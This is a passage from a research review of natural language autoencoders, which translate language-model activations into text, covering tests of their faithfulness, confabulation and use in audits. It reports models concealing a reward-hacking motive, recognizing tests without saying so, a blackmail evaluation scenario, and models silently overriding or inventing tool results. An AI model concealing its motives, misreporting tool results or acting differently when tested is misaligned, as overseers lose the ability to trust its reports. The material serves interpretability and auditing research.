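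| Whether it is about sport | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The score for language was close to chance, and Chalnev suspected this was because the decoder had trained only on English. Adding other languages to the training text raised the score to 78.5%.

The same loss is clearer in arithmetic. Chalnev took activations from the end of expressions with two-digit answers, such as "4 * 7 =". None of the 50 descriptions contained the right answer, and most gave familiar numbers such as 5, 10, 12 or 15 whatever the problem was. A probe on the same activations identified the answer's first digit every time, so the activations did hold that digit. The activation oracles had failed in a similar way, but without a probe it was unclear whether their activations held the answer.

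### The planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the NLA's descriptions against other evidence in several cases. In the simplest, Claude Opus 4.6 has to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ends the second line with "rabbit". Earlier research on Claude Haiku 3.5 found that the model was already considering rhymes such as "rabbit" at the end of the first line. The NLA's description of Opus 4.6's state at the line break also mentioned a rabbit repeatedly, but it quoted a sentence about a white jacket that isn't in the prompt.

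The description alone is weak evidence of a plan, because a verbalizer that recovered "carrot" and "grab it" from the activation could easily generate "rabbit" from those words alone.

The independent check was the steering experiment in which the researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, which changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. They also changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". If Δ is the difference between the two rebuilt activations, the change to the state at the line break was

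*h* ← *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

An α of 0.5 makes the added vector half as long as the state. At that strength or above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The result shows that a change at the line break can affect a rhyme several words later, and that the reconstructor has learned directions that the target can use. It is weaker evidence that Opus 4.6 had planned "rabbit". The researchers recognize that adding a vector for "mouse" might make the model write about mice regardless of what it had planned.

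They also tried replacing the whole state with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier research had located the plan. The plan in Opus 4.6 may be at a different layer or spread over several tokens.

In a second steering experiment, the edited description did not contain the desired answer. The prompt asked for an odd number but also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took descriptions of the state at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered with the difference. This produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. A general boost to the word "penalty" would not easily explain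 this. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear when the researchers ran the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

### Unexpected replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the user wrote in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker writing in a second language. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the word "vodka" was not the cause.

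They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. For each conversation, they counted how often the descriptions named that language and how often they named other foreign languages. The descriptions persistently named the correct language long before the switch, while mentions of the others stayed near zero. A general tendency to mention foreign languages would not produce this pattern.

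The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that some prompts in the training data had been translated into English while their replies were left in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for small signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found examples that matched.

This is better independent evidence than the steering of the rhyme, because neither the verbalizer nor the reconstructor had any part in it. The descriptions led to a specific, unusual and correct prediction about the data. Still, correctly predicting the cause does not establish where each mention of Russian came from. The researchers usually build their NLAs from early versions of Claude models, so the verbalizer may have learned the same association from the same faulty data. It could then have recovered the wording of the prompt and added "Russian"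 itself. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would further test the cause.

The case also shows why it can be useful that an NLA describes an activation without being given a question, which might hint at the answer. Someone using an activation oracle would have had to think of asking whether the user seemed Russian, and that question could have suggested the answer, as the mention of a shekel did to the LatentQA decoder.

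### Tests during training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves. They used five tasks in which they knew what an activation was likely to contain, and a language model tried to predict the known answer from the description. Scores generally rose with the FVE for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On a classification task, the score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%.

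The researchers point out that a model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The tests can track progress within a training run, but they therefore can't show that the descriptions reveal anything beyond the text. FVE is also a poor way to compare models, since Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE but the best scores on four of the five tasks.

The two models might also have developed a hidden code, much as the Pixel Auto-Encoder did. To check, the researchers shuffled the descriptions' paragraphs, paraphrased the text or translated it into French before passing it to the reconstructor. These changes would have broken a code that relied on exact words or their order, but each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

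But a false meaning would survive. For example, the false wording from Dingeto's synthetic experiments would still be false in French, and probably just as useful to the reconstructor.

Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially. One removed contradictory statements, and the other shortened each description to two or three sentences. The researchers expected this, because both remove information. But two contradictory statements can't both be true, so the drop in FVE after removing them suggests that false statements may also help the reconstructor.

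The researchers also compared the descriptions with the sparse-autoencoder features active in the same activations, and found strong agreement. The features are a useful check because the calculation that produces them is much simpler than a verbalizer's, which leaves less room for invented details. However, the descriptions were often more specific than the features could confirm. Comparing each description with features from an unrelated activation would show how much of the agreement comes from broad topics that fit many texts.

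In one case, the researchers used features to check a whole account of the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that answer. To check this, the researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

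### False claims about the text

The descriptions often contain plainly false claims about the input text. The rate of these claims stayed roughly flat throughout the main training, even as reconstruction improved, and writing quality fell steadily. Neither result is surprising, because training rewards accuracy and good writing only to the extent that they help the reconstructor.

To study the false claims, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract statements from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and check them against the text. Claims about themes were right more often than those that named people or things or quoted exact words. For a passage on Korean historical records, a description might correctly identify the subject and then mention a famous chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not name. Most false claims were at least related to the text.

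Themes must have an advantage partly because they are vague. "Korean history" is true of far more passages than the title of one chronicle, so a guess at the theme is more likely to be right. Checking the claims against a different passage on a similar subject would measure how much vagueness contributes.

True claims were also more likely to recur. The researchers described the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token appeared in the descriptions of earlier ones. Readers can use recurrence as a practical rule for judging claims, but it is not a strict test. The ten descriptions come from the same verbalizer and similar activations, so a mistake that is likely under the prior can recur too.

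The reconstructor was less useful for checking individual claims. Deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. But these differences were too noisy to rely on for any single text.

A claim can also be false about the text but true of the activation. A model reading about Korean records might well represent the famous chronicle without seeing its name. For this reason, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls such claims implausible rather than false. The larger problem is that claims about what a model suspects or intends can't be checked against the text. The error rates that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured apply only to claims about the input.

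### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Before releasing a model, Anthropic puts it in simulated situations where it could do something harmful. In one, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and the test is whether it blackmails the engineer. If the model represents the situation as a test, its behaviour may not show what it would do in real use. Models sometimes state this suspicion in their reasoning. Opus 4.6 did not do so in one transcript, but the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

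No one can check directly whether the model represented the scenario as a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should make such a representation more or less likely and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. For each transcript, they generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from the model's responses. They counted the transcript as showing awareness of being tested if an automated grader found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. The grader's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

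This rule is very sensitive. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and the errors were independent, it would flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

of transcripts by mistake. The rates therefore mean little without a comparison.

The first comparison was between tests and real use. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, and both were about designing evaluations.

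For the second comparison, the researchers steered the model using the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt. They added or subtracted this vector at every layer. On all six evaluations they sampled, adding the vector raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered that awareness.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just run the experiment in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

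The first and third comparisons have the same weakness, because both change the text. A verbalizer that recovered "multiple-choice chemistry question" from an activation could infer that this was probably a test. Some descriptions named SWE-bench, which suggests that the verbalizer knew the benchmark's format, whether or not the target was representing the task as a test. As a control, researchers could give a language model only the transcripts and ask whether each one was a test. If its answers followed the same pattern, researchers could not use these two comparisons to tell the target's awareness from the verbalizer's inference.

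Steering is a better test because the prompt stays the same. But the researchers added the vector to the same activations that the verbalizer reads. The result shows that the verbalizer can recognize a direction associated with testing, but it is weaker evidence about whether that direction is normally active in the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate, plausibly, that the verbalizer has less opportunity to infer things than a model answering a follow-up question, because it receives one activation instead of the whole conversation. They also argue that the verbalizer may report honestly even if the target would not, because the verbalizer is rewarded for describing the activation fully.

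The method can also miss awareness of being tested, even when the model states it in writing. On the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions indicated. Part of the gap arises because only 50 tokens were sampled from responses of several thousand, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

The researchers therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model assigned a 20% probability to being tested. The three comparisons support that use, but they give much less support to reading a single sentence, such as the one about a "constructed scenario", as the model's own thought.

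### Finding a hidden motive

The researchers also tested whether NLAs help with an audit in which the right answer is known. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study. According to the documents, the reward models that score AI responses in training have 52 odd preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. An AI agent had to discover that the target was exploiting known flaws in reward models.

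According to Anthropic, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in the answer, and found NLA descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases in reward models.

The prior is a particular concern here because the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and think that the NLA's training drew out knowledge the model already had. An auditor may not care whether the knowledge came from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights, since the target has it either way. But the success rate can't show that the descriptions were faithful to the activations. A verbalizer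 built from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a better test, like the Taboo oracle, which was trained only on the original Gemma.

One result suggests that the activations mattered. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from an NLA trained two thirds of the way through mentioned only individual preferences. If the explanations' content came only from the verbalizer's weights, the choice of layer should have made less difference. The difference between layers also means that someone who trained an NLA on the wrong one could miss the motive.

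### Other limits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list limitations that better training might not remove. The verbalizer is a black box, so they can't tell which part of an activation led to which claim. Because it is a complete language model, it can also add its own inferences. It may be unable to express some information. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to put the trigger into words even when other methods can detect it in the activations.

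With enough training, the verbalizer might also learn to copy the input text or develop a code, since either could produce good reconstructions. The descriptions already quote some sentences word for word. The researchers have not seen copied text come to dominate the descriptions, and many of the training texts were too long to fit into one.

The compute required limits how widely the method can be used. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing each activation then takes several hundred tokens, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine, and may miss a thought that appears only briefly.

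## Independent tests of natural language autoencoders

Anthropic released its NLA training code and several finished NLAs for open models, so other researchers could test the method. Most of their experiments use models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and rely on other language models as judges, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models such as Claude.

### Whether good reconstruction means a true description

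In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue that a description can allow the right activation to be reconstructed while being wrong about what the activation does. In their example, one part of a description identifies the state by its response to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the other explains its role as the model's choice to break bad news gently. If the reconstructor needs only the first part, deleting the second, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the score.

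They contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced its answer, "Austin", to a feature for Texas. When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This test could have shown that the explanation was wrong, which the reconstruction score can't do because it doesn't test what a description implies about the model's behaviour.

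Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description changed Claude's rhyme about half the time, which could be taken as evidence that the description's words matter. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit shows only that "mouse" picks out a direction the model responds to. The steering tested the state's role, and the reconstruction score would have been just as high for any other word that led to the same vector. This seems right, but it concerns what the score can detect, not how often descriptions are wrong.

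Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a proof of a similar point. Take any rule σ that swaps texts one for one. A new verbalizer writes σ(*z*) wherever the old one wrote *z*, and a new reconstructor undoes the swap before rebuilding the activation:

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(*z*))) = AR(*z*)

Every rebuilt activation is the same as before, so every reconstruction score is too. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for dogs, and σ swaps the words "cat" and "dog":

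| Activation | Original description | Rebuilt | Swapped description | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, (1, 0) | "cat" | (1, 0) | "dog" | (1, 0) |
| Dog, (0, 1) | "dog" | (0, 1) | "cat" | (0, 1) |

Both versions have a perfect FVE of 1, but a person reading the swapped descriptions would be wrong every time. So even a perfect FVE doesn't guarantee that descriptions mean what they appear to mean.

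The proof shows that such pairs are possible, but not that training produces them. Denamganaï accepts that among NLAs trained in practice, better reconstruction may still accompany truer descriptions. The warm start teaches the verbalizer ordinary English, and completely swapping "cat" and "dog" would incur a large penalty for departing from it. The penalty for naming the wrong Korean king would probably be much smaller.

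In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B to test the effect of a false warm start. They warm-started one on Claude's usual summaries and the other on statements Claude wrote that were related to the text but false. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of each NLA's claims about 1,000 new texts were plausible.

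| | Usual summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after the main training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after the main training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well, although its descriptions made less than a tenth as many plausible claims. Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. The first is that the reconstructor may mostly need the text's last words, which Claude almost always quoted correctly even when told to write falsehoods. Most of each description would then be filler. Earlier work had found that deleting a description's last paragraph, which covers the last token, ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely affects it. The second explanation is that the false claims may vary with the text in a way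 that the reconstructor can decode, like the swapped "cat" and "dog", which would make the description closer to a code.

Training does remove some false content. In another experiment, every summary in the warm start ended by saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to every description, then dropped it within the first 100 iterations of the main training, which ran for about 780. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it gave the reconstructor no information, and it took up space in descriptions limited to 150 tokens. Invented details that vary with the text can survive because they may help the reconstructor.

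### Whether confabulation falls with training

A confabulation is a fluent, specific claim that the source does not support. In Anthropic's own tests, the rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat during training. In Zhang and Turner's ordinary NLA, the share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also reports that confabulation increased. The researchers trained new NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B using Anthropic's method. A judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compared each claim with the source text and separately counted writing defects such as unfinished sentences. An index combining unsupported claims and writing defects rose along with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models. Any two quantities that rise during training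 will be correlated, so this does not show that better reconstruction requires more confabulation, and the researchers leave that question open.

They also tested four of the NLAs Anthropic had released. The last two columns show how well the judge, when it saw only the description, answered questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense, and picked the text's true continuation from ten options.

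| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions about the text | True continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

One example helps explain how descriptions with so many errors can be so informative. A text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name behind a stage name. The Qwen NLA's description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but they show that the text was giving someone's real name, and two have surnames spelled similarly to "Grizzell".

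To test for more specific information, Lek and colleagues used pairs of similar texts that give different answers to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ on who lent the book. Without a description, the judge was at chance. The descriptions became more informative during training, even though they also became less accurate. With the right description, the probability the judge typically assigned to the correct answer rose from 0.60–0.67, depending on the model, to 0.68–0.82.

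The larger models in the table had fewer unsupported claims, and Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 seems to do even better. According to Zhang and Turner, 64% of its claims about themes were right, compared with 28% for named people or things and 24% for details. Different judges produced these figures, so the comparison is rough. Denamganaï also cites a test by Blank and colleagues on Qwen3.6 27B, in which nearly every description contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

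### A reward for more than the average

Lek and colleagues think that part of the problem is how the reward measures reconstruction. A description usually fits many possible activations, but the reconstructor has to return a single vector. If all the vectors have length 1, its lowest possible average squared error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Information that leaves this average unchanged can't lower the error.

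Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out the last two, but the remaining pair still averages to zero. The lowest error is 2 with or without the description, so the description earns no reward even though it is true and halves the possibilities.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, turns reconstruction into a denoising task like the one used to train diffusion models. The reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and tries to remove the noise. If the activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5), the copy is almost as close to (0, 1) as to the right answer. Without a description, the best guess lies between the two. The description "horizontal" rules out (0, 1), so the guess moves toward (1, 0) and the error falls. When the errors are added up over many noise levels, the new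 reward gives "horizontal" an advantage of about log 2, the information gained by halving the possibilities.

Flow-NLA reduced both confabulation and writing defects:

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard reward | Flow-NLA | Writing defects per description, standard reward | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
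| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The standard-reward figures come from the researchers' own training runs. With the new reward, the descriptions stayed about as useful, scoring within 4 percentage points of the standard version's on each task. Most claims were still unsupported, because the new reward mainly kept confabulation from rising above its level after the warm start.

The four-direction example shows why Flow-NLA can reward more information, but not why that information should be true. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can still favour unsupported wording, and that technical differences between the runs make it harder to attribute the improvement to the reward alone. The judge also left out claims about the model's hidden processing, so the measured improvement doesn't cover the claims an auditor would care about most.

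### Whether individual claims affect the reconstruction

Dingeto tested which claims the reconstruction depends on by having a language model rewrite descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B, changing one specific claim at a time. The test covered 1,517 claims. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the original descriptions scored 0.84. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1% of cases (4.2% with a threshold of 0.02, and 1.6% with 0.10).

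These figures are lower bounds because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, a related test detected it only 28% of the time. Repetition may hide other effects, since a description that mentions Korea three times may work just as well after one mention changes. The results also depend on which language model edits the descriptions. One model made valid edits only 68% of the time and often rewrote too much, which made claims seem about seven times as important as they were. Dingeto used another model, whose edits were valid 99% of the time.

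Few claims mattered individually, but descriptions kept only 4% of their score after Dingeto masked all the content words. They kept 89% after paraphrasing, so the score seems to depend on the gist. Linear probes recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as well as they recovered the gist. Many of the facts may be missing from the activations, in which case a verbalizer that has learned to write specific details would have to invent them.

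Šekrst and Geld suggest that an auditor could check a claim about what a state does by editing the claim and seeing whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the auditor would mark the claim as unverified. If it does, the auditor would steer the model with the difference and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Dingeto tested a different kind of claim, but if that result also holds for claims about what a state does, very few would pass the first step.

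### Private codes

Dingeto also looked for codes like the swapped "cat" and "dog" in small models trained on synthetic stories. Each story followed a template with slots for a name, place, object, activity and ending, so Dingeto knew the right answers exactly. Dingeto recorded the activation after the name, place and object had appeared but before the activity and ending.

In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer described Mia as being at a market with a mirror, then painting and finding a shell. The reconstruction scored 0.94. Changing the true word "Mia" lowered the score by only 0.01, while changing the false words "market", "mirror" and "paint" lowered it by 0.10 to 0.14. The false words therefore helped identify the activation. The model hadn't yet read what Mia's activity was, so "paint" could not have been a report of it.

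Codes like this developed in all five runs of standard training. To confirm that each code was private to a verbalizer and its reconstructor, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. For the coded parts of the story, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims that had affected the reconstruction before still did, so the drop was not simply due to the new reconstructor being less accurate overall.

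It is much less clear whether released NLAs use codes like these. Denamganaï cites work by Anurin in which one model's reconstructor could use descriptions written for another model. Switching reconstructors made reconstruction worse by the equivalent of 20% to 60% of the improvement from the main training. That rules out a code that only one pair can use, but not smaller conventions. Anurin concluded that the descriptions work largely as summaries of the input, despite containing many invented quotations.

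### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, changes the target model instead of the verbalizer. While the target trains, small linear classifiers try to read chosen content from its hidden states, and their error becomes part of the training objective:

total loss = language-modelling loss + *w* × classifier loss

Here *w* is the weight given to the classifiers. In the synthetic stories, new verbalizers trained on the resulting models stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared.

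The results were weaker on Pythia 160M, a small pretrained language model. Dingeto chose 64 common words and trained the model to record which ones had appeared recently. The training had no clear effect on its language modelling. Forty-four percent of the words a new verbalizer gave were true, up from 6% without RECAP, but the reconstruction still depended on many false words.

Independent probes did better than the verbalizer. With RECAP, they ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without it. In another test, an adversary replaced true words in a description with the false words that kept the reconstruction score highest. These lowered the score about 87% less than random false words would have. The RECAP probe still ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time, while the ordinary model's probe performed at chance.

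RECAP lacks much of what makes an NLA attractive, because someone has to decide in advance which content should stay readable. The probe had no advantage on words outside the chosen set. After 250 steps of further training without the classifiers, a new probe's accuracy at identifying one of the 64 words also fell from 99% to 32%, though using the classifiers on every tenth step preserved most of the benefit. A readable activation also shows only what the model stores, and patching these activations barely changed its behaviour.

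### Whether a reader can tell a true account from a close false one

An auditor might use a description to choose between two similar accounts of what happened. Denamganaï tested this use with about 95 real conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each conversation, another language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight other versions of the account, each with one or two claims changed. One version changed a "reality-shifting" adventure to a "time-traveling" one.

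A separate language model read the NLA's description of an activation from near the end of the conversation and picked an account. Its score was the share of rival accounts ranked below the true one, with ties counting as half. For a shuffled baseline, Denamganaï gave the same model a description from another conversation. The gain is the share of the distance from this baseline to a perfect score that the matching description covered.

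With Qwen, the reader scored 0.615 against a baseline of 0.563, a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or about 12%. The baseline was above 0.5 because the rivals were edited copies of the true account, and the edits left clues about which one was the original. In a second version, Denamganaï paraphrased the true account to remove clues from its wording.

| What the reader saw | Gain, original wording | Gain, paraphrased |
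|---|---|---|
| Qwen NLA's description | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Gemma NLA's description | 26% | 25% |
| The conversation itself | 99.7% | 91.8% |

The descriptions were much better at identifying the conversation than at getting its details right. When the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, the reader given Qwen's descriptions scored 0.857. Similarly, the descriptions from Chalnev's NLA nearly always led back to the right activation but often got the details wrong.

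The test's design partly explains the near-perfect result from the conversation. A judge that had read the conversation removed any rival it found convincing, which left only rivals that a reader of the conversation could reject. Denamganaï had to design this filter carefully because the judge was biased. When shown two true accounts, it chose the same one in both orders only 28% of the time.

A single activation may not contain every detail of a conversation, so a low gain also doesn't prove that the verbalizer lost the information. A linear probe on Qwen's activations gained 17% with the original wording and 5% with the paraphrase, and the 5% gain was not distinguishable from zero. Either way, an auditor could not rely on the description for details like these.

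Denamganaï also used the lineups to test for private codes, by having a reconstructor read the descriptions. On Qwen's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did about as well as Qwen's own. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more than Qwen's with the original wording but 18 points fewer with the paraphrase. Private codes may therefore affect Gemma's NLA, but they can't explain why both NLAs do poorly.

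### Whether a hint caused the answer

An auditor who has the conversation can read what was said, so an NLA would be more useful for finding out what the conversation doesn't show, such as why a model chose an answer. Denamganaï tested this use with multiple-choice questions that the models answered without written reasoning.

Suppose the model answers B when it gets no hint. If the prompt mentions a professor who favours D and the model switches to D, the hint caused the answer. If the professor favours B and the model still answers B, the hint didn't change the answer. Both conversations show a hint followed by the suggested answer, so only the run without a hint reveals the difference. The reader had to choose between an account in which the hint caused the answer and one in which it didn't.

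Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the other hints usually pointed to the right one. A reader who knew the correct answers could therefore guess which hints had changed an answer without learning anything about the model. To remove this shortcut, Denamganaï also scored the test on questions where every hint pointed to a wrong option.

No method that read the NLA's descriptions gained more than 8% with either model, and the main language-model reader gained nothing with Qwen. None of the 465 descriptions of Qwen's activations or the 630 of Gemma's mentioned a hint. But a linear probe trained on the same kind of activation ranked the two cases correctly 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% for Gemma, where chance is 50%.

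The probe could have used the same shortcut if the activations showed that the hinted option was wrong. The best evidence against this comes from questions where Qwen's own answer was also wrong, so knowing the right answer would not help. In one of the two question sets, the probe was right on 84% of these questions, though there were so few that the uncertainty ranged from 67% to 96%. At least some information about the hint's effect therefore seems to be in the activation but missing from the description.

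The comparison is somewhat unfair to the NLA, because the probe was trained on this exact question, while the verbalizer's descriptions were open-ended. The descriptions also covered only the token just before the answer, and descriptions of other tokens might have mentioned the hint. An activation oracle did no better, but Denamganaï asked it only to describe the text and used a layer it had not been trained on. Asking it directly about the hint would be a better test of what oracles can do.

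### Auditing tasks and better training

The most encouraging results come from Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Their work is not fully independent, since Mossing works at Anthropic and helped develop NLAs. They trained NLAs for Qwen3 8B and tested them on tasks that resemble real audits.

One task was to infer a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. Qwen answered more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the text for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. Li and colleagues had not found such an advantage over a text-only control with earlier methods. However, the verbalizer had been trained on summaries by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it may only have learned to put into words what Qwen could already infer. A fairer control would train a copy of Qwen to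 write the same summaries directly from the text. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen, so the text contained clues that a more capable model could use.

In another task, Qwen had to look something up with a broken tool. The researchers kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations mentioned phrases like "mock license records", which suggests that Qwen represented the result as fake. The judge flagged descriptions of honest transcripts only about 1% of the time. But results varied too much between training runs for the researchers to compare versions of the NLA on this task.

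Bazzani and Mossing also built an improved NLA that receives activations from 28 layers, along with a learned summary of the activations at earlier tokens. For the last 50 iterations of training, a judge rewards true claims that it can check and penalizes false ones. This noticeably reduced false claims and had little effect on most other scores, although the NLA became worse at naming concepts added by steering.

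Using the judge throughout training was less successful because the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the supervised one wrote only "likely university setting". This description made fewer mistakes but contained less information. Lek and colleagues also point out that rewarding truth about the text can push the verbalizer toward describing the text instead of the activation. Since Claude Opus 4.8 both gave the reward and measured the final accuracy, some of the improvement may reflect what that model tends to score highly.

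Training for longer did not always help. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 iterations. Over the next 400, the NLAs generally kept getting better at revealing secret words, but got worse at identifying a book's period and at naming the method Qwen had used to solve a maths problem. Reconstruction improved throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that further training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful to the reconstructor.

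An extreme case would be a verbalizer that copies the text, and one experiment moved in that direction. When the NLA received activations from 12 neighbouring tokens, it quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive source tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64. The copying had not yet clearly hurt the other scores.

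Their own hint test was less encouraging. Qwen received 30 questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked, and a judge used the NLA's description to decide whether the mark had misled it. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 iterations, and none of the changes to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. They cite CHIVE, a 2026 evaluation by Karvonen and colleagues that tests whether interpretability tools help predict how edits to a prompt will change a model's behaviour. In that evaluation, several methods that read activations, including NLAs, helped no more than the transcript alone.

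By contrast, Denamganaï's probe detected information about a hint's effect that the descriptions left out. The two hint tests used different models and different kinds of hint, so both findings could be right. Training a similar probe on the activations from Bazzani and Mossing's test would show whether their NLAs are missing information or the activations contain little of it.

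## What models report about themselves when asked

When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers also traced the computation with an attribution graph, which showed a different method. Some features produced an approximate sum near 92, while others used the last digits, 6 and 9, to produce a final digit of 5. Together these gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

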